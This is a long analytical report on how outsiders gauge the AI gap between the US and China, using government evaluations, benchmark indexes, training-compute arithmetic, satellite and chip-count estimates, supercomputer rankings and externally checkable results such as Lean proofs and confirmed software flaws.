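CAISI, which compares American and Chinese models, is part of the US government. When it published an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says the center "likely has its own political agenda". It also objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one.

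Political pressure could affect the choice of tests, and outsiders can't rerun PortBench to check its results. The test conditions could also favor one side. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI measured the capabilities of American models after switching off system-level safeguards that the public can't switch off. This makes sense as a way to measure what American companies can build, but it can give their models higher scores than a customer would get, especially on hacking tasks.

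CAISI's methods address some of these concerns. It reproduced the Chinese developers' own scores on public tests before relying on its setup. It used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. It has also published findings that favor Chinese models. It found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven tests, and it had described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 as a sign of growing depth in China's AI sector.

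Epoch AI, a private institute that uses a different method, finds a lag similar to CAISI's, which is the best evidence that CAISI's figure isn't a political invention. Epoch's scores put Kimi K2.6, released in the same month that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, five to eight months behind. CAISI's figure is at the high end of that range. The claim that the gap is widening is weaker, because CAISI's next assessment found a shorter lag, though it used different tests. If CAISI published a dated list of its tests before running them, outsiders could confirm that it hadn't picked them to suit the result.

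### Kimi K3 on its developer's tests and on others

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, with results on 35 benchmarks. By Moonshot's figures, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Some outside results were also strong. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked above Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking while costing 40% less, and that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests.

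Moonshot's list of benchmarks left out several areas. scaling01 counted 12 benchmarks for vision, 12 for work as an agent, 8 for coding and 3 for knowledge and reasoning. None covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics. Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old, in Epoch AI's first results on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

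The results in cybersecurity were worse. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together within a week of its announcement. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests:

- **ExploitBench** gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome and asks it to build attacks. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.
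- **The Last Ones** is a simulated attack on a company network, in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

These results are preliminary. The two institutes ran only a selection of tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. Results on the same test can also shift. CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on ExploitBench in early July, and the joint assessment put it at 24% two weeks later. That three-point change is much smaller than the gap Shen reported between Kimi K3 and the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's uneven abilities.

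The choice of tests also explains why scaling01 found two different lags. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 ranked between Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. On the ECI, it ranked between GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March. By scaling01's count, agents and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Moonshot had also emphasized these areas.

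scaling01 considers the ECI a better measure of general ability and the Artificial Analysis index a measure of everyday usefulness. That seems fair, but the ECI figure was itself an early estimate that relied partly on Moonshot's own scores. It put Kimi K3 at 155.5, with a range from 153.9 to 158.2. Epoch AI's later rating of 157.3 was higher but within that range.

### How version 5 moved the gap from 3 points to 12

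Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026. Schock (2026) reported in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* that it scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, 11 points more than Kimi K3 and three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it had also overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

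Four days later, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58, but Kimi K3.1 Pro fell to 46, again behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57. The firm had removed three tests, added two and revised three others. The new tests were FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project's maintainer would accept a model's changes, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks.

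The published scores and weights show where most of the 12 points come from:

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond (exam questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | At most 28% | At least 2.7 |
| CritPt v2 (physics research) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

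Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have scored more than 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, because that was the best result Artificial Analysis reported for any model it classed as open-weight. These four tests carry half the weight of the index but account for at least 11 points of the 12-point gap. An index made only of them would show a gap of about 22 points, while one made of the other five tests would show about two points or less. Those five include Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%.

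The gap also depends on the American model's effort setting. At its lowest setting, Opus 5.5 was 11 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of 12 ahead.

Along with version 5, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale. The 93-day figure in EconoTimes comes from this index and gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap as a length of time. The same article also gives the gap as a difference in scores, with the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the firm's Intelligence Index.

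### Open against closed, China against the United States

Artificial Analysis described the change from 3 points to 12 as a widening gap between open-weight and closed models. It was also the gap between Moonshot's model and the American leader, and people often treat the open-closed and China-US comparisons as one. Epoch AI points out that the two give similar results because nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights, while the leading American ones are closed.

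The gap between American and Chinese models can still differ from the gap between closed and open-weight models. In Stanford HAI's data from March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points on Arena. The same American model was also the best closed model, and it led the best open-weight model, GLM-5, by 49 points. The second gap was larger because Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview wasn't open-weight.

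Which country leads can depend on whether a tracker compares all models or only open-weight ones. In October, the United States led overall, but China was well ahead among open-weight models, with Kimi K3 scoring 44 on the Artificial Analysis index against 26 for the leading American open-weight model.

Version 5 mixed up the categories by ranking Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight before its weights were public, although Artificial Analysis' own page on the model, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, had listed it as proprietary. On October 27, the gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points whether or not the weights were public, but the gap between closed and open-weight models was 26 points when Kimi K3.1 Pro was correctly counted as closed.

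Epoch AI has separately measured the lag between open and closed models. In October 2025, it estimated the lag at three months, with an average difference of about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and an average difference of 8 points since January. At the usual rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would be almost seven months, so a lag given in months needs its method stated as well as its date.

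The gap between the countries matters for economic and military competition, while the gap between open and closed models indicates how long governments have before anyone can download a model with a given ability and remove its safeguards. UK AISI tracks the second gap for cyberattacks and estimated it at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model had matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks. Moonshot had released the weights in November. The lag between the two companies' models was therefore about four months from launch to launch, and about five months from the launch of Anthropic's closed model to the release of weights that anyone could download. If Moonshot had kept the weights private, the four-month lag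 would have been the same, but there would have been no matching open-weight model from which to measure the other lag.

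## What can computing resources reveal about a model outsiders cannot run?

If a developer keeps a model to itself, outsiders can't test it, but they can still estimate the computing power used to train it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips running for weeks, and the developer has to obtain the chips, house them and supply them with electricity. Estimates based on evidence of these activities can show that a claimed model is impossible, or that a country has enough chips to train one, but not how good the model is.

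### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three ways to work out a model's training compute when the developer doesn't publish it.

One starts from the hardware. An analyst multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and their utilization, which is the share of peak speed they reach in practice. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so utilization in large training runs is usually 30% to 50%. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, one version of its image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, which can each perform 125 trillion operations per second. Epoch assumed 30% utilization and calculated

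$$2{,}500\times 86{,}400\times 1.25\times10^{14}\times 0.3\approx 8.1\times10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Utilization is often a guess. In a study of training trends, Epoch AI had estimates of it for only 22 models.

Another way is to count the operations. For each token of training text, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more to learn from the result. A model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens therefore needs about

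$$C\approx 6ND$$

Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so $N$ includes only the active ones. Epoch prefers this method when it has the details, because it doesn't require a guess about utilization.

When almost nothing else is known about a model, Epoch infers its compute from its benchmark scores. For each benchmark, Epoch fits a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses these curves to estimate how much compute would normally produce the model's scores.

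The benchmark method is circular if an analyst then uses its compute estimate to judge the model's ability. Suppose developers in the invented country of Southland find a better training method and use $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model whose scores would normally require $6\times10^{24}$. The benchmark method will give an estimate of $6\times10^{24}$. An analyst who compares the scores with that figure will find nothing unusual and miss the better training method. If outsiders can't run the model, the only scores available may be the developer's own, and inflated scores will produce an inflated compute estimate.

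Epoch AI estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. It tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how compute affects benchmark scores, and its database has a field for filtering them out. The estimates are safer in other uses, such as Epoch's January 2025 comparison of training compute in China and elsewhere. Epoch used them for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that adding them barely changed the result.

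Epoch gives each estimate one of three confidence labels, each with a range meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges below are for an estimate of $10^{25}$ FLOP.

| Label | Margin | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | $3.3\times10^{24}$ to $3\times10^{25}$ | Reported figures, or hardware details with only utilization missing |
| Likely | 10 times | $10^{24}$ to $10^{26}$ | An important detail missing, such as numerical precision |
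| Speculative | 31 times | $3.2\times10^{23}$ to $3.1\times10^{26}$ | Plausible guesses about chips and training time |

Epoch's compute figure for GPT-4 is classed as speculative because it relies on secondhand reports. The top of the range for speculative figures is almost a thousand times the bottom.

### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is a good test of these methods because its developer published so much about it. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting operations gives

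$$6\times(37\times10^{9})\times(14.8\times10^{12})\approx 3.3\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

DeepSeek also reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same computing speed but slower connections between chips, as SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, notes. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about $9.9\times10^{14}$ operations per second. The utilization implied by the two sets of figures is

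$$\frac{3.3\times10^{24}}{(2.788\times10^{6})\times3{,}600\times(9.9\times10^{14})}\approx 33\%$$

A third of peak speed is within the usual range, so the reported data, model size and chip hours fit together.

DeepSeek complicated the calculation by using 8-bit numbers for most of the heavy arithmetic, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. It kept some sensitive steps, such as attention, at higher precision, so the true peak for this mixture is between the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds. Measured against the 8-bit peak, utilization was only about 17%.

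Epoch AI calculated 23% against the 8-bit peak because it assumed that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800 that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. DeepSeek describes groups of eight chips joined by Nvidia's NVLink and NVSwitch connections, which suggests it had the faster version. Another DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), measures utilization against the 16-bit peak but includes attention operations that the $6ND$ rule leaves out, so its method would give a percentage higher than 33% for the same run.

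Epoch found no evidence that DeepSeek had underreported its training hours, though many people suspected the company of understating its costs. It concluded that the reported hours were "if anything high" for such a model. Low utilization means that DeepSeek used more chip time than an efficient run would need. Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train efficiently because different experts are on different chips, which must constantly exchange data. Epoch estimated that a single stage of this traffic could have taken 11 days of the 55-day run if all of it had gone over the slower network between machines. DeepSeek reduced the delay by sending data while the chips were computing and by limiting how many machines each token could reach.

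Outsiders can confirm only some of these inputs. The weights are public, so anyone can check the number of parameters, as Epoch did from the model's configuration file. The token count and chip hours come from DeepSeek alone, and a dishonest developer could invent two figures that agree. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much data as it reported in the same number of hours, utilization would have been 66% of the 16-bit peak or 33% of the 8-bit peak, which is still possible. Ten times as much data would have required more than the chips' maximum speed, so the check would expose an understatement that large. It can't rule out unreported chip hours, because a badly run cluster can waste any amount of time.

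The same arithmetic can test claims about a model that no outsider has seen. Suppose Southland announces a model with 500 billion active parameters and says it trained the model on 20 trillion tokens in 60 days with 4,000 H100s. The training would need $6\times10^{25}$ FLOP. The chips, running at peak speed for all 60 days, could do about $2\times10^{25}$ in 16-bit arithmetic or $4\times10^{25}$ in 8-bit, so the claim must be false. At a more realistic 40% of the 16-bit peak, the run would take over 14 months. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a real claim of this kind by the Chinese company Meituan, which said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

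### What the $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get a training cost of $5.576 million. About 96% of this was for the main training run. DeepSeek says the total excludes earlier research and experiments on "architectures, algorithms, or data". The total also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

The total also includes only 5,000 chip hours, or $10,000, for the final stages of training. In those stages, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from one of its R1 models, which presumably had a separate training cost.

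Outside estimates were far higher, mostly because they measured other things:

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-AI | V3's final training run, at rental prices | $5.576 million |
| Epoch AI | Chip time to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1 | About $1 million more |
| SemiAnalysis | DeepSeek's servers | About $1.6 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | Operating them | $944 million |

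According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. DeepSeek shared them with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, and the two companies also used them for trading, research and answering users. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, about 4% of that number. The $1.6 billion figure is almost 300 times DeepSeek's, but both could be right, since the larger figure is the price of the whole fleet and DeepSeek's is the rent for a small part of it for two months.

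The low figure is suitable for estimating the cost of repeating the final run with DeepSeek's training method, while the high one is more useful to a government that wants to know what it would take to build a company like DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis's numbers are less certain because they rest on its own estimates of DeepSeek's chips, whereas anyone can check DeepSeek's multiplication.

### Data centers seen from space

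When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders have to start with physical evidence. Satellite images show the equipment that cools and powers a data center's chips, but not the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how analysts identify cooling towers by their large circular fans, backup generators by their arrangement in rows, and substations by their transformers and steel frames.

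The report applies this to Colossus, a data center that the American company xAI built in Memphis. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts (MW) for one new substation. A third substation in the images was about the same size, so an analyst could infer another 150 MW, which the utility later confirmed. Epoch's estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published 300 MW. TechSpot reports that such estimates can vary by up to a factor of two depending on fan speed.

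Images are more reliable for checking construction dates. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. An image from less than three weeks earlier showed parts of the foundation still missing. Khazna had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later postponed completion of the first phase to December 2026.

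Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses the same kind of evidence to track a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, China, from land clearing in October 2023. Epoch judged that a building was running when its structure was complete and images showed colored streaks on the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning. By August 2026, it estimated that the site had 170 MW of power for computing equipment and chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. This equivalence is based on rated speed, so a chip half as fast as an H100 counts as half. For the next building, Epoch relied on a local government notice about a completion filing and assumed that installing the servers would take another three months.

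Converting a site's megawatts to computing speed requires knowing which chips it uses. Epoch assumes that Horinger has Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C. If the site had H100s instead, the same 170 MW could run about 130,000 of them, at about 1.3 kilowatts each including the rest of the server. A wrong guess about the chips could therefore make the estimate more than a third too low, even if the power figure is right.

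Even a correct estimate of a site's capacity may not reveal who uses it or for what. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts another site in Inner Mongolia at 108,000 H100-equivalents on December 5, 2026, but says only that ByteDance is "possibly" the owner and user of the chips. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in the same region to answer users' requests, and has no current plan to train models on them. An analyst who saw the finished building could easily mistake it for a training cluster.

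Small clusters are easy to miss. The Federation of American Scientists' guide focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller ones may be in ordinary buildings. The cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 needed less than 3 MW, if its servers used as much power as standard H100 servers.

### Counting chips

Analysts can estimate how many chips a country has made, bought or smuggled, instead of looking for data centers. None of these figures is exact. Epoch AI notes that most companies don't disclose their chip sales, so it estimates Nvidia's and AMD's from revenue.

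SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Production estimates depend partly on yield, the share of chips that work, which SemiAnalysis describes as poor at Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC. They also depend on the supply of the scarcest component. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as Huawei's main constraint in 2026, so counting only processors could overestimate how many finished chips Huawei can sell.

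A teardown, in which engineers open a chip and examine it under a microscope, helps with such estimates. It can show the size of the processor, the manufacturing process and often who made the memory. An analyst can use the size to work out how many processors fit on one silicon wafer. But a teardown of one chip can't show how many others exist, or whether the factory still makes them the same way.

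Customs records show legal imports and sometimes provide evidence of illegal ones. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But customs offices can classify the same shipment differently, so the mismatch suggests smuggling without proving it.

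Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. It based much of this estimate on public indictments and journalism, which describe smugglers who were caught or exposed. Estimating the rest requires an assumption about how many smugglers went undetected.

Procurement records and job advertisements can provide details about a particular organization's computing resources. A public tender for AI servers may name the chip, the quantity and the delivery date, although the buyer may cancel the order or receive something else. A job advertisement for engineers who can program Ascend chips suggests that a company uses them, but doesn't show how many it has. Recruiters also have a reason to exaggerate. Vietnam Insiders reports that DeepSeek's hiring pitches promised "unlimited access to 10,000 GPUs". That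 promise is consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips, but also with a much smaller total, such as 12,000.

### How much computing capacity China has

Epoch's median estimate of China's smuggled AI computing capacity is about a third of its estimate for the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If only the smuggled amount is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 million to 2.9 million. The true uncertainty is wider because Huawei's output is also an estimate. In Epoch's customs-based data, released in October 2026, China accounts for about 10% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and the United States accounts for 72%.

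ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* gives two higher estimates. Aqib Zakaria, one of the newsletter's writers, added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague then estimated how much computing China's AI services would need and got 2.8 million. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the colleague already knew Zakaria's answer and admits to a good deal of guesswork. Cloud services may explain part of the difference from Epoch's 2 million, since Epoch's smuggling estimate covers only chips physically in China.

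Chinese state media provide another check. Trivium China (2026) relays their figure of 277 exaflops for Inner Mongolia in May, or about 17% of China's total, which implies about 1,600 exaflops nationally. (An exaflop is $10^{18}$ operations per second.) A figure in exaflops is of little use without its arithmetic precision. If the national total refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is at the bottom of the range from Epoch's figures, but if it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, it equals only about 0.8 million.

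Records of individual clusters are much less complete than these national estimates. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced an Epoch dataset that covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. US Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. They also left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information about it. Adding up known Chinese clusters would therefore greatly understate the total.

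All of these estimates also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months. H100-equivalents measure only rated speed, but a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and software, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China by rated speed, but cautioned that real performance may differ. It also reports that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

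### Supercomputers that disappeared from the list

Analysts had a similar problem with China's scientific supercomputers. The TOP500 list has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993. Operators enter by running a standard calculation called Linpack and submitting the result, so a country can leave the ranking by not submitting.

China once had 134 machines on the list. Data Center Dynamics reports that in 2019 Chinese operators submitted two machines that would have taken first and second place, at about 315 and 260 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop), but withdrew them before publication. The American machine Summit, then in first place, had 148.6 petaflops. China later built two exascale machines, OceanLight and Tianhe-3, and submitted neither. Ling reports a likely reason from Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, who speculated that holding first place might provoke further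 American restrictions on technology.

Outsiders learned about the machines from scientific papers. Chinese teams submitted research done on them for the Gordon Bell Prize, a major supercomputing award, and The Next Platform notes that these papers established that the machines existed and were in use. In *New Sunway*, Lockwood reconstructed OceanLight's design from such papers. The papers give its processor count as 107,520, 107,250 or 107,136, which differ by less than half a percent. Its location was less certain, and Lockwood gave it as "(maybe) Qingdao".

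Speed was harder to infer than size. One prizewinning paper reported 1.2 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, but Linpack uses 64-bit numbers, which take longer to process. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* warns against comparing 32-bit and 64-bit results. Data Center Dynamics gives outside estimates that OceanLight sustains 1.05 exaflops and Tianhe-3 sustains 1.3. Dongarra was more cautious, telling the South China Morning Post in *No sign of China’s new supercomputers among world’s Top500* that "their performance remains a mystery" without benchmark results.

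In June 2026, a Chinese machine led the TOP500 list for the first time since 2017. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen built with Chinese processors, reached 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan at 1.809. China's return to the list is only partial, though Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* described it as the end of years of absence. China had 30 machines on the June list, against 162 for the United States, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

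LineShine still ranked first in November, and TOP500 (2026) states that no other big Chinese system was reported. If the outside estimates are right, Tianhe-3 and OceanLight would rank fourth and fifth, and China would have three of the top five machines instead of one. Nobody has been able to check those estimates against a Linpack result.

The list is weak evidence about AI in either country. On a test with lower-precision arithmetic, which is closer to AI work, LineShine came fourth, at less than half El Capitan's speed. American cloud companies mostly don't submit their AI clusters to it. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, a technology policy researcher, as saying that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they did.

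### Why compute doesn't determine capability

A shortage of chips can make a claimed model impossible, but training one can take fewer chips than national totals might suggest. At the efficiency DeepSeek reported, 1,000 H100s could train another DeepSeek-V3 in just under four months. China's estimated capacity is about 2,000 times that of those 1,000 chips, so such estimates can't show whether a secret model of V3's size exists.

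Two models with the same training compute can also differ widely in ability. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored significantly worse on benchmarks. Epoch attributes the difference to V3's better algorithms and suspects better training data helped too. If Epoch had estimated V3's compute from its scores, using a curve fitted to models like Llama, the result would have been more than twice the true figure.

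Ranking countries' models by compute alone can greatly overstate the difference in their capabilities. In January 2025, Epoch found that the training compute of leading Chinese models had grown by 2.9 times a year since late 2021, against 4.8 times elsewhere. At their slower rate, Chinese developers would need about two years to reach the level that others had already reached, which implies a gap of roughly eight times. Yet a month later, DeepSeek-R1 was almost level with OpenAI's o1 on Arena.

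Distillation weakens the connection further, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's outputs benefits from compute that someone else used. Computing power also matters after training, because a model such as Claude Opus 5.5 scores much higher when it works longer on each problem. A country with few chips might train an excellent model but be unable to run it at full effort for many users.

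Even good information about a company's chips doesn't show how much of its capacity goes to its best models. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between research, cloud customers and other products, even though its parent company, Alphabet, publishes detailed accounts.

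Rented chips are the largest gap in the estimates of China's computing power. Chinese companies can generally rent computing power in foreign data centers legally, and cloud providers don't publish how much they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the possible amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is an upper limit, not a likely value, because it assumes access to much of the computing power that American laboratories leave unused. The lower figure would still add about a third to the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents inside China. A model trained on rented chips abroad would not appear in satellite images of China or Chinese customs records.

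## Can published results or trusted witnesses stand in for a test?

A developer that won't let outsiders run its model can still publish a result from it, such as a proof or a software flaw it found, for anyone to check. If the result is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it in confidence to someone the public trusts. Both kinds of evidence concern what a model has done, unlike an estimate of computing power. With a confidential briefing, though, the public can't check the result and has to rely on whoever saw it.

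### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof can run to hundreds of pages, and an expert may need months to find a mistake in it. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, automates most of this checking. The author writes every step in Lean's notation, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms and earlier results. Anyone can download the proof and repeat the check without having to trust the model or its developer.

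The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that proofs checked by the program Lean are very sensitive to the wording of the theorem's statement, which often still takes a human expert to check. If the statement mistakenly assumes that some number is both even and odd, Lean will accept a proof of anything, because anything follows from a contradiction. A developer could also slip in a convenient axiom, although Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. The check is most convincing for a famous theorem whose statement other people wrote in Lean before the developer started work.

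### Answers that are hard to find but easy to check

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it. Working out by hand that 8,051 is 83 × 97 takes a while, but confirming it takes seconds. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor-core time, and a laptop can check the result almost instantly by multiplying the two factors.

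Suppose a foreign university sends the invented country of Southland a 617-digit number, the size used in the RSA-2048 encryption standard, and Southland replies with its two prime factors. Southland has then proved, without revealing its method, that it could factor the number. The university has to choose the number, because Southland could otherwise multiply two large primes and claim to have factored the product. The university also has to keep the factors safe from spies. Even then, the answer doesn't show that an AI model found the factors, because Southland might have a quantum computer or a mathematician with a new idea.

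*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. The two attacks differ in how easily outsiders can check them. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a reduced version that the scheme's designers had set as a challenge. As Green points out, anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the key.

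The AES attack needs $2^{89}$ cipher operations, and the target must first encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing. At $10^{18}$ encryptions a second, those encryptions alone would take more than a million years. Nobody can run the attack, so experts have to check on paper whether it is faster than a 2013 attack. Green isn't sure the speed-up would be real in practice.

### Software flaws confirmed by other people

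A developer can also report flaws to a program's maintainers, the people who look after its code. Many flaws are easy to confirm because they make the program crash or misuse memory in a way that standard tools detect. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that they sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and that all of them were real. Previously unknown flaws are also useful as evidence because a model can't have memorized them from its training data.

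Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The 629 fixes are the strongest evidence in the table, because maintainers generally don't work for Anthropic and have little reason to change their code for an imaginary flaw. The other counts are weaker because Anthropic engaged the security firms, it sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without the firms' check, and "acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied. But fixes take time, so 629 is probably far below the number of real flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes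 checking and fixing flaws, rather than finding them, as what now limits progress.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company also revised its totals for reports and acknowledgments downward from October to November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

### Who graded the mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. Contestants write proofs, so somebody has to grade them. In 2025, several AI companies announced results at the level of a medal, but they had used different graders:

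| Developer | Result | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 35 of 42 points (gold) | The olympiad's own graders |
| OpenAI | 35 of 42 points (gold) | Three former medalists whom OpenAI recruited |
| ByteDance | 30 of 42 points (silver) | The olympiad confirmed the score, and Lean checked complete proofs |
| Harmonic | Five of six problems | Lean |

Google DeepMind's score was at first better established than OpenAI's, because the contest's own graders marked it, while OpenAI chose its graders, who may have been more lenient. This soon mattered less, since both companies published their solutions for any mathematician to read. The Chinese company ByteDance scored lower but published its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. An outsider with no mathematical skill could run that check, though someone still had to confirm that the Lean statements matched the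 contest's problems.

Official grading covers only the answers. Gregor Dolinar, president of the International Mathematical Olympiad, said in 2025 that the organizers could not validate how much computing power the AI companies had used, whether people had helped or whether the results were reproducible.

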